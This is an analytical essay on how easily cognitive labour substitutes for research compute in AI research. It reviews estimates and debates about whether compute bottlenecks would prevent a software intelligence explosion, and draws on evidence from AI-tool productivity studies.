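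That reply works only if the error is unrelated to relative prices. Compute became cheaper throughout the period, so an error that grew or shrank steadily would be closely related to relative prices. If companies did more experiments per training run over time, the true σ in the raw-compute version is even higher than 2.58. The three companies' ratios show that the fraction varies between companies, but each ratio covers only one period, so they can't be used to tell how the fraction changed.

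### Do AI companies minimise their costs?

Another critic in the same discussion doubted that the companies choose inputs the way the equation requires. When σ is near one, a cost-minimising company's spending on each input is proportional to the effect of a 1% increase in that input on research output. The critic guessed that doubling the number of researchers at Anthropic would multiply research output by 1.5, and doubling the number of chips would multiply it by 1.18. On those figures, Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The critic put the actual ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that.

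Whitfill and Wu answered that the best available figures were for OpenAI, which had reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That gives a salary-to-compute ratio of 0.7 and reduces the mismatch to a factor of about 3.5. But the $1 billion figure spreads costs over several years. If all of the roughly $4.5 billion of R&D compute outside final training runs went to research, the ratio falls to 0.16 and the mismatch grows to a factor of about 16.

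The mismatch could simply mean that the critic's guesses about productivity are wrong. But the critic also gave several reasons why companies' spending might not follow market prices:

- Some compute came through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and may not have cost the market price.
- Employees received much of their pay in shares, whose value had risen enormously since 2017.
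- Training and managing new staff may have limited hiring more than wages did.
- Companies may have bought compute early, to serve customers or to prepare for automated research.

Whitfill and Wu accepted the general point. They added that the cost of rapid hiring and bulk discounts on chips may have changed over the period and biased their estimate of σ. They suggested controlling for the previous year's staff numbers as a partial remedy.

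Most of these problems would make the raw-compute estimate of 2.58 too high. If a company wanted more researchers but could not absorb them, its compute per employee rose by more than prices alone would explain. If it got compute at a discount or paid staff in shares that were rising fast in value, relative prices changed by more than the data show, and it responded to them less strongly than the estimate implies.

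The study also treats every unit of labour as identical. A third critic suggested that even if extra staff are a poor substitute for compute, greater speed or ability might substitute for it better, though AI companies cannot buy much of either. Nobody can test this with data from human staff, and Whitfill and Wu agreed that it was a gap.

### When a software intelligence explosion is possible

To see what σ implies for AI progress, Whitfill and Wu suppose that an AI can fully replace human AI researchers. Better algorithms let a company run more copies of it on the same chips, so cognitive labour grows in proportion to the quality of algorithms, A. They hold research compute and all other hardware fixed. They then use the research production function from the first section to ask whether the growth of A becomes explosive. In that function, λ measures the gain from parallel effort and β measures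 the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

| Elasticity between cognitive labour and research compute | Condition for explosive growth |
| --- | --- |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) · λ > β |
| σ above 1 | λ > β |

When σ is below one, fixed research compute puts a ceiling on research output, however many AI researchers there are. Once output is near the ceiling, growth can speed up only if each advance makes the next one easier (a negative β). In that case, a constant number of human researchers would eventually have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

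When σ is above one, research output eventually rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Explosive growth then requires only that the returns to research, λ/β, exceed one, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles the quality of algorithms. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated these returns using published papers as a rough measure of research effort. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, both high enough for explosive growth.

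At σ = 1, extra thinking can still raise research output without limit, but only in proportion to labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour and divides the returns by three. The central estimates fall to 0.42 and 0.63, which are too low for an explosion, so even this middle case may not be enough to produce one.

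These conditions describe the long run. Even with σ below one, a sudden influx of AI researchers could raise research output up to the ceiling, and the resulting burst of progress might be large before it faded.

### Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

The condition for σ below one assumes that better algorithms increase the supply of thinking but not the number of experiments a company can run. In the online discussion, a critic objected that they should increase both. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train and run a model, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips, so neither input falls behind the other.

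A now multiplies both inputs. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output at any elasticity, so research output rises in proportion to A. The condition for explosive growth therefore becomes λ > β, even when σ is below one. Whitfill and Wu called this an update to their view.

The simple form of the objection requires algorithms to improve equally quickly for thinking and for experiments. Whitfill and Wu worked out the case where the two rates differ. With σ below one, the slower improvement holds back the other, so an explosion requires either returns to research above one for both or, as before, that ideas for making thinking more efficient get easier to find. With σ above one, high returns for either are enough. The elasticity therefore matters most when only one kind of efficiency can sustain its own acceleration.

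Some evidence suggests that experiments are the slower side. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the returns to research equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that effort has roughly tripled each year. Tadepalli's main source implies that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, which gives returns of just over one for thinking. For the first and largest stage of training, Cunningham and colleagues cite efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Those rates give returns of about 0.8 and 0.4 for experiments, too low for an explosion. But other estimates of algorithmic progress that they cite range from threefold to tenfold a year, so the returns for experiments could also be high enough.

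Progress has been slower at small scale, but that might change if compute stopped growing. Companies have been scaling up their training runs for years, so they have had little reason to look for algorithms that work best on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with fixed compute might focus its research on small runs instead. But if recent algorithms work only because training runs keep growing, progress would stall without more compute.

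The objection also depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If it must be near the size of the largest training run, better algorithms do not increase the number of useful experiments a company can run. Better algorithms make each experiment more informative, but they also make the largest model more capable, and the two effects cancel. A company could avoid this by freezing the capability of its largest model. Each improvement would then let it train an equally capable model with less compute and run more experiments at that smaller size. The critic thought a company could do this for a while, build up an enormous AI workforce, and only then use it to develop more capable models. Whitfill and Wu said they needed to think more about this.

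Accepting the objection also means re-estimating σ, because better algorithms lower the price of effective compute and chip prices don't reflect this. Whitfill and Wu reran the raw-compute regression on the assumption that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months. The estimate fell from 2.58 (standard error 0.10) to 0.89 (standard error 0.12). Their appendix describes this result as qualitatively similar to the others, even though the estimate moved from above one to below it.

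The fall from 2.58 to 0.89 is probably too large. Whitfill and Wu's revised equation adjusts the price of compute for better algorithms but not the quantity. If each chip does more useful work, effective compute per employee has also grown faster than raw compute per employee. In the earlier example, adjusting only the price would cut σ from 1.6 to 0.4, while adjusting both gives about 1.2. When prices and quantities grow steadily, an estimate that starts above one moves closer to one under the full adjustment but never falls below it. The 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that compute and labour are complements, though the adjustment suggests that 2.58 is too high.

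## The dispute over the ceiling that compute sets on AI research

Before Whitfill and Wu published estimates using data from AI companies, researchers debated the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and research compute using a figure from manufacturing. This elasticity is different from the one between research tasks. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argued that a shortage of research compute would probably stop a software intelligence explosion early. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

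### The argument from manufacturing

Erdil and Barnett would consider an explosion about as likely as not if research effort were the only input to software progress, but they think AI research also needs data from experiments. Among the software fields Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in both experimental compute and software efficiency, each about three- to fourfold a year. Erdil and Barnett concede that this doesn't show how far extra thinking could replace experiments.

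They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used Oberfield and Raval's elasticity of 0.7 between capital and labour in US manufacturing. They thought an elasticity that low would make an explosion fizzle out after "less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

Davidson could not tell where that last claim came from, but it follows from the model in the previous section, in which growth keeps accelerating only while labour's share multiplied by the returns to research is above one. If labour's share starts at one half and σ is 0.7, the share falls to one third after a fivefold improvement in algorithms, so the acceleration stops there even if returns are three. Returns would have to be about 3.7 for the acceleration to last through a tenfold improvement. That is above the 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence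 explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes from Ho and Whitfill.

### Where the sixfold ceiling comes from

Davidson rebuilt the argument as a limit on speed:

pace of software progress = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute, L is cognitive labour and γ is the weight on compute. Both inputs and the pace equal 1 today, so the ceiling from the first section becomes γ^(1/ρ). Equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 give 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, which Davidson rounds to six. The −0.4 is rounded from −0.43, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.7 and gives a ceiling of 5.0.

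The equal weights affect the ceiling as much as the elasticity does. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share of research spending between 59% and 75%, with a central value of about two thirds. The table shows the ceiling for a compute weight of two thirds and for two other weights.

| ρ | σ | Compute weight 1/3 | Compute weight 1/2 | Compute weight 2/3 |
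| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 1,500 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 59,000 | 1,024 | 58 |

In an online discussion of the note, Davidson defended equal weights by arguing that companies pay top researchers very high salaries while those researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs must still be valuable. That rules out a weight near zero or one, but it is consistent with either one half or two thirds. At a ρ of −0.2, raising the weight from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

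### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives reasons to distrust the borrowed elasticity estimate in several of his replies. Elasticities are hard to estimate, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Davidson explains the higher long-run estimates with a hypothesis from Charles Jones: when labour suddenly becomes abundant, a shortage of equipment limits it at first, but people later invent methods that suit the new mix. A workforce of fast-thinking AIs might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. In principle it could even replace compute with thought by doing a neural network's arithmetic in its head, though Davidson doesn't expect this to be practical. The reorganisation could take longer, however, because finding methods that use fewer experiments may itself require experiments, and faster thinking wouldn't make those run any sooner.

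Estimates of the elasticity also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. With equal weights, doubling cognitive labour raises the pace of research by 38% at a ρ of −0.4 and by 41% at a ρ of zero. These cases would be hard to distinguish using data from a twofold range, even though the first has a ceiling of 5.7 times the initial pace and the second has none. This is a serious problem for the sixfold figure and equally for any other ceiling, including the higher ones that Davidson prefers.

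Other replies rely on differences between AI research and factory work. Factory studies measure the effect of more workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right, better staff alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7. But the CES function counts smarter researchers as more cognitive labour, and the ceiling holds however large that input becomes. Greater intelligence could push progress past the ceiling only if it lets researchers learn more from the same compute.

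Davidson lists several ways AI researchers could get more out of a fixed supply of compute. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of the software and work at smaller scale. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for each experiment at a given capability. Whitfill and Wu accepted this objection in part. Manufacturers have no clear equivalent of a smaller experiment, so Davidson expects factory data to exaggerate the bottleneck.

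How far experiments can shrink is an empirical question. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago research which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. They also point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve those extrapolations.

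Davidson adds that there are several routes to better AI, and that the compute objection holds only if a lack of compute would block all of them. One is scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Another is training on data that models generate themselves. A company with abundant cognitive labour would choose whichever route needed the least compute. This is a good reason to expect a higher elasticity than in a factory with one fixed process, but the company could exhaust the routes that need little compute.

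Davidson's own estimate depends most on a reply about the ceiling itself. If a company could add trillions of maximally intelligent AI researchers today, Davidson considers it implausible that progress would become less than 10 times as fast, and somewhat implausible that it would become less than 30 times as fast. With equal weights, a ceiling of at least 10 times requires a ρ above about −0.3, and a ceiling of at least 30 times requires a ρ above about −0.2. Davidson therefore settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1.

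That range is a judgement about the maximum speed converted into an elasticity, so it isn't independent evidence that the maximum speed is high. The conversion also depends on the equal weights. With a compute weight of two thirds, the same limits of 10 and 30 require a ρ above about −0.18 and −0.12, respectively.

Davidson expects the exact value of ρ within his range to make little difference in the early stages of an explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Leading companies employ thousands, so cognitive labour could rise about a thousandfold. With equal weights, that would speed up progress about 5-fold at a ρ of −0.4, 10-fold at −0.2 and 32-fold at zero. After a 100,000-fold rise, the speed-ups would be 5.5-fold, 20-fold and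 316-fold. The two ends of Davidson's range, −0.2 and zero, therefore already differ by a factor of three at the start.

A fast start doesn't guarantee an explosion, which also depends on the returns to research. Davidson, whose earlier work assumed a ρ of zero, considers the returns in that case "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. Under Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, those returns would fall short, even with equal weights.

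### A hundred-million-fold rise in compute

The history of AI research provides another test. In the discussion of Davidson's note, a critic pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, an image-recognition network, while the number of people working on frontier AI had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two inputs were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made one of them nearly worthless at some point.

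If labour has risen 3,000-fold since AlexNet, compute per researcher has risen about 30,000-fold. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal shares for the two inputs today, compute's share in AlexNet's time was 98%, and doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up progress by only about 1%. If the shares were instead equal in AlexNet's time, compute's share today would be under 2%, and companies would have little reason to buy more of it. Neither result is believable. With a ρ of −0.2, compute's share would be 89% in AlexNet's time in the first case and 11% today in the second, which is still somewhat implausible but less so. Davidson found the argument compelling against the simple model and moved further towards values above −0.2.

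Another participant objected that compute became far cheaper over the same period while wages rose, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher at any elasticity above zero. A rising ratio of compute to researchers therefore doesn't by itself show that the two are substitutes.

This objection is correct, but falling prices probably can't reconcile an elasticity of 0.7 with the data. Suppose compute became 30% cheaper every year for 13 years, about 100-fold in total, and wages rose tenfold. Compute would then have become 1,000 times cheaper relative to labour. At σ = 0.7, a cost-minimising company would have raised its compute per researcher about 126-fold, but the actual rise was around 30,000-fold. Matching that rise would take a σ of about 1.5, which is above one, as is Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate. The gap would be smaller if better tools had made each researcher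 much more productive, because effective labour would then have grown faster than the number of researchers.

A low elasticity is more plausible if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest training run. Training runs have grown along with compute, so the number of these experiments may have changed little. Davidson guessed in the discussion that effective research labour, after allowing for duplicated work and declining average quality, had grown about tenfold in a decade. With a ρ of −0.4 and a fixed number of experiments, that growth would raise the experiments' share from 50% to 72%. Experiments would have become a tighter bottleneck, but extra researchers would still be useful, which is roughly what AI companies report.

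Davidson's note uses the same history against this version. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. A commenter answered that the relevant count may be the number a single company can run. A company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the full size, which would be as many near-frontier experiments as before. Without records of what companies ran, this history doesn't favour either side.

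### A company of slower researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the ceiling from below. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total amount of compute:

- **SlowCorp** has 800 researchers, none better than today's median, and one week to work.
- **NormalCorp** resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers of mixed ability and one year.
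- **AutomatedCorp** has 200,000 researchers, all world-class, and 50 years. It stands for a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people.

Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements. The step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should bring at least a tenfold gain, and Greenblatt's best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks slower and weaker researchers would severely reduce a company's progress, but faster and better ones would barely increase it, has to explain why the returns to speed and skill run out at exactly the level of today's staff.

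The steps in headcount differ in size on purpose, because large teams duplicate more work. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that going from 800 to 4,000 researchers and going from 4,000 to 200,000 each multiply effective labour by roughly three. Combined with the 50-fold difference in time, each step multiplies effective labour by about 155, before accounting for differences in ability.

The argument requires a symmetry that a CES function lacks when its inputs are complements. With equal weights at NormalCorp and a ρ of −0.4, cutting effective labour 155-fold slows progress 37-fold, while raising it 155-fold speeds progress up only about fourfold. At σ = 1, both factors would be about 12. Someone who accepts the sixfold ceiling can therefore agree that SlowCorp would do terribly and still deny that AutomatedCorp would do very well.

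Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection with an example from farming. A farm with a hundredth of the water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps. NormalCorp might have a similar balance of staff and chips, since companies choose how to divide their money between the two. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because compute has varied more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet without making either staff or compute useless, and because companies can't buy much faster or better employees at any price. The thought experiment therefore relies on the historical argument, and has the same weakness if the experiments that matter are those near the frontier.

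A variant imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than people but have the same computers. They could construct the same three companies and wonder whether returns stop at their own level. Davidson answered a similar example in the discussion by noting that such aliens would have more compute than they could use and would not ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more, which is some evidence that compute limits them. But Davidson also doubted that extra compute would be useless to the aliens, because they could run automated searches over many designs, much as evolution produced intelligence by trial and error with almost no thinking.

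### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills but 30 times the thinking speed, which makes 900 times as much cognitive labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on additional compute of their own. The researchers then estimated how long it would take to make the progress that ordinarily takes a given number of years.

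| Researcher | Progress over 3 to 5 ordinary years | Progress over longer periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years in 2 (1.5 times as fast) | 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 (2 to 3 times) |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 (3.3 times) | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | 60 years in 3 (20 times) |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 (10 times) | 10 years in 3 or 4 (2.5 to 3.3 times) |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 (3 times) | 10 years in 1 or 2 (5 to 10 times) |

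Forethought summarises the answers as 2 to 20 times. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They disagreed most about how much using compute better could help. Researcher 3 thought running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible could make the experimental part of a project ten times as fast, while Researcher 1 expected a gain of 5%. One researcher warned that some techniques work only at large scale. For example, training on human feedback improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

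With equal weights, a 900-fold rise in labour doubles the pace at a σ of 0.5 and multiplies it by 20 at a σ of about 0.93. A ρ of −0.4 multiplies it by 4.8, well inside the range. The interviews are therefore compatible with both Erdil and Barnett's elasticity and Davidson's, though three of the four short-term answers are closer to Erdil and Barnett's. The interviews are also weak evidence, because Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks they mainly represent researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also differs from a software intelligence explosion, in which compute would stay fixed and the AI researchers would keep improving.

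### What the two sides agree on

Both sides accepted that AI may one day do all the thinking in AI research, that ideas get harder to find and that experiments need compute. They both used the CES function to frame the question and acknowledged that nobody had measured its elasticity for AI research. Erdil and Barnett called an explosion unlikely by default but could not rule out an elasticity of one or more. Davidson gave an explosion a 10% to 40% chance, defining it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware. He was unsure whether he disagreed with Epoch AI at all.

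Erdil and Barnett start from manufacturing, which they treat as a reasonable guide to the elasticity until better data exist, while Davidson gives more weight to what AI researchers could do if thinking were abundant. They also disagree about whether useful experiments can stay small as models grow. This second disagreement matters more because it determines whether the history of compute counts against a low elasticity and whether better algorithms relieve the compute shortage.

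In 2025, Davidson argued that gains in algorithmic efficiency completely undercut the sceptical case. By September 2026, his public position had become more cautious. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed". They read the limited data as showing that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but they consider it unclear whether experiments do. If so, more efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck by themselves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines a different bottleneck, tasks that resist automation, and finds that explosive growth remains possible if automation advances fast enough.

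Epoch AI's writers hold different positions. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects a software-only explosion, mostly because of the need for experimental compute and real-world data, while Ho and Whitfill argue that more modelling of existing data will settle little. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour in the same way, perhaps with AI workers to save money. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

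Doubling the number of researchers while holding compute fixed is probably too small a change to ask managers about. They would have to distinguish a 38% gain in progress from a 41% gain to tell a sixfold ceiling from no ceiling. Ten times the researchers with the same compute would produce 2.4 times the progress with a sixfold ceiling and 3.2 times without one. An experiment could detect that difference, but few managers have seen their research staff grow tenfold without more compute.

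## What measured speedups from AI tools reveal about the elasticity

AI tools already make some technical work several times faster, which suggests a way to estimate the elasticity between tasks without relying on estimates from factories. Suppose AI multiplies the output of some tasks by m, while people put the same effort as before into everything else. The fixed-effort formula from the first section then gives the rise in total output in terms of m, σ and the weight s of the AI-assisted tasks (their share of total cost before AI arrived). If we measure m, s and the rise in total output, we can solve for σ. Most existing studies measure only one or two of these three quantities.

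### Coding activity and software releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year would have included many people who were using AI without leaving a public trace.

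The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone and hand back finished changes. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of code changes) but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

Developers may adopt new tools just before busy periods, which would exaggerate the tools' measured effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for supervised agents alone. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the rise with AI tools, but probably not most of it.

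The study covers only public code, and the release figures come only from developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. No single group went from no AI through all three generations of tools, so the totals add up effects from different people. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022, and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025.

If commits measure coding output and releases measure final output, m is 2.8 and total output rises by a factor of 1.3. The table shows the σ these figures imply for different weights on coding. The last column replaces commits with lines of code, which rose 17.3-fold.

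| Weight of coding (s) | σ implied by commits | σ implied by lines of code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The estimate based on commits implies that coding and the other tasks are strong complements if the weight is 50%, but substitutes if it is 20%. The study has no data on how developers divide their time, so its results don't show which weight is right.

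Even if the weight were known, σ could still fall within a wide range. The standard errors imply a true rise in releases of roughly 20% to 40%, if the errors for autocomplete and agents are independent. At a weight of 30%, that range corresponds to a σ between 0.4 and 1.3.

Releases are also not research output. Extra code may substitute for the other tasks in a research project more or less easily than for the work of preparing a release.

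### An estimate of 0.25 from six stages of production

Demirer and colleagues work around the missing weight by examining software production in six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests (proposed changes that wait for review), projects and releases. At each stage after the first, a CES function combines the previous stage's output with the effort put into the current one.

Autocomplete speeds up only the writing of code. Demirer and colleagues therefore start with the 228% increase it causes in lines of code and apply the same formula five times, using the gain at each stage as m for the next. They assume that σ and the weight on the previous stage's output are the same throughout, which leaves two unknowns to fit to five observed gains. The weight mainly determines how quickly the gain fades overall, while σ determines at which stages most of the loss occurs. When σ is low,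 most of the loss comes right after coding, and the remaining gain then fades slowly.

The best fit is a weight of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25. For comparison, the table includes predictions for two higher elasticities, each with its best-fitting weight (0.56 at σ = 0.5 and 0.44 at σ = 1).

| Stage | Observed gain from autocomplete | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 64% | 69% |
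| Commits | 36% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 14% | 11% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 7% | 5% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 4% | 2% |

The low elasticity fits better largely because the gain hardly falls after pull requests. But the gain in releases is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 2% to 18%. The assumption of equal weights also matters a lot. Reviewing code and packaging a release are different activities, and there is no obvious reason the previous stage's output should count equally in both. If the weights could differ between stages, an elasticity of one would fit the five gains even more closely than 0.25 does in the table.

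Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and do not claim to have identified the true production function. In the abstract, they describe 0.25 as the elasticity between AI and human effort. But in the model it is the elasticity between the output of one stage and the effort at the next, so it is closer to an elasticity between tasks.

### Delays, shifting effort and quality

The release figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after a developer adopted the tool. Code takes time to become a release, and the effect of agents on releases built up gradually over those months. If releases were still catching up with the code, the calculations above underestimate the elasticity.

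The implied σ could also be too high, because both calculations assume that developers put no extra effort into the later stages. If they spent some of the time saved on reviewing and testing, that effort caused part of the rise in releases. At a coding weight of 30%, a 10% increase in effort on everything else would lower the implied σ from 0.7 to 0.4.

Agents can also speed up the later stages directly. When Demirer and colleagues applied the autocomplete estimates to supervised agents, the model's predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two thirds too low. They take this as a sign that agents help with more than writing code. If so, the true σ is lower than an estimate that attributes every extra release to coding.

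Quality is harder to account for because it can change in both the code and the releases. Agents tend to write wordier code, so a 17-fold rise in lines exaggerates the rise in useful code. A release might contain more features than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain, or it might contain software that nobody wants.

App stores provide some evidence on the last possibility. Before agents spread, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month, and by April 2026 the figure was about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. If use is the right measure of output, the gain is close to zero, which implies a σ close to zero at any weight. But Demirer and colleagues point out that users have limited attention, so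 more apps may compete for the same audience. Measuring research output by citations would create a similar problem, because more papers would compete for the same readers.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, about their own gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

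METR expected this gap because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken weeks by hand but matters little to the project. The time saved looks large, but the researcher would not have built the dashboard without AI.

That kind of shift is substitution between tasks. If a job required tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), people would keep the same mix of tasks, and the gains in speed and value would be equal. A gap between the two gains therefore suggests that σ is above zero, provided the answers are accurate and speed refers to the tasks people now do with AI.

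The size of the gap doesn't determine σ, though. Suppose a worker spends a third of their time on tasks that AI makes four times as fast. If σ = 2, they would shift two thirds of their time to those tasks. A month's work with AI would then have taken three months without it, and would be twice as valuable as a month's work without it. But σ = 0.5 gives the same threefold speed and twofold value if the worker originally spent 40% of their time on tasks that AI makes about 15 times as fast. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the worker divided their time before AI. METR asked respondents how they divide their time now, but has not yet analysed those answers in detail.

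The answers may also be wrong. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. In an earlier METR trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about that result. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

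### Productivity forecasts at several elasticities

For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic had estimates of how much its Claude models speed up different tasks and how much time workers spend on each, but no measure of the resulting output. It therefore assumed a value for σ and calculated the gain in output, instead of inferring σ from a measured gain. The calculation used a million chat conversations and a million records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

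Within each occupation, the calculation combines task speedups in a CES function weighted by working time. Tasks without data count as having no speedup. Anthropic then adds up the gains across occupations, weighted by wages.

At σ = 1, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. The figure falls to 0.7–0.9 points at σ = 0.5 and rises to 2.2–2.6 points at σ = 1.5. Estimates based on business data are more sensitive to σ because businesses use Claude for a narrower set of tasks. Accounting for tasks at which Claude fails lowers the figure at σ = 1 to 1.0–1.2 points.

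The forecast depends even more on which tasks count as sped up. The 1.8-point forecast includes only tasks that appear at least 200 times in a sample. Including every task that appears at least 15 times in the chat data would raise it to about 5 points, a larger change than moving σ from 0.5 to 1.5. These figures concern ordinary jobs across the economy, and they show how much σ affects the forecast but are not evidence of its value.

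### A labour-market estimate of 1.17

Chen and Meng (2026) estimated an elasticity between tasks in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, as part of a model of AI and inequality. They chose values for five unknowns so that the model would reproduce six published figures, such as how far AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers. Their estimate of σ is 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64 and a 95% interval from 0.25 to 5.0. The upper end is exactly 5.000, probably because their search stopped at a preset limit.

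The estimate is imprecise because five of the six published figures barely constrain σ. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the sixth, a 2.5-percentage-point fall in the wage premium for education in routine cognitive work. That figure has an error of about 40% and comes from research published in 2017, before today's AI tools existed.

The estimate of 1.17 shouldn't count as evidence that tasks are substitutes, even in ordinary work, because its link to σ is also doubtful. Chen and Meng argue that AI lowers the price of the tasks it helps with when σ is above one and raises it when σ is below one. But in a CES function, a task that becomes more plentiful gets relatively cheaper at any elasticity. Only its share of spending depends on σ in this way, rising when σ is above one and falling when σ is below one.

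### Measuring the elasticity in research

The missing task weights for AI research may already exist inside Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's model research and development into 378 task categories. According to Tadepalli, they weighted each category by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't combine them with other data.

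Researchers could repeat such a catalogue and estimate σ from changes in spending, as in the studies of factories. If a set of tasks makes up 30% of research costs and becomes ten times cheaper relative to the rest, its share of costs would fall to 12% at σ = 0.5, stay at 30% at σ = 1 and rise to 81% at σ = 2.

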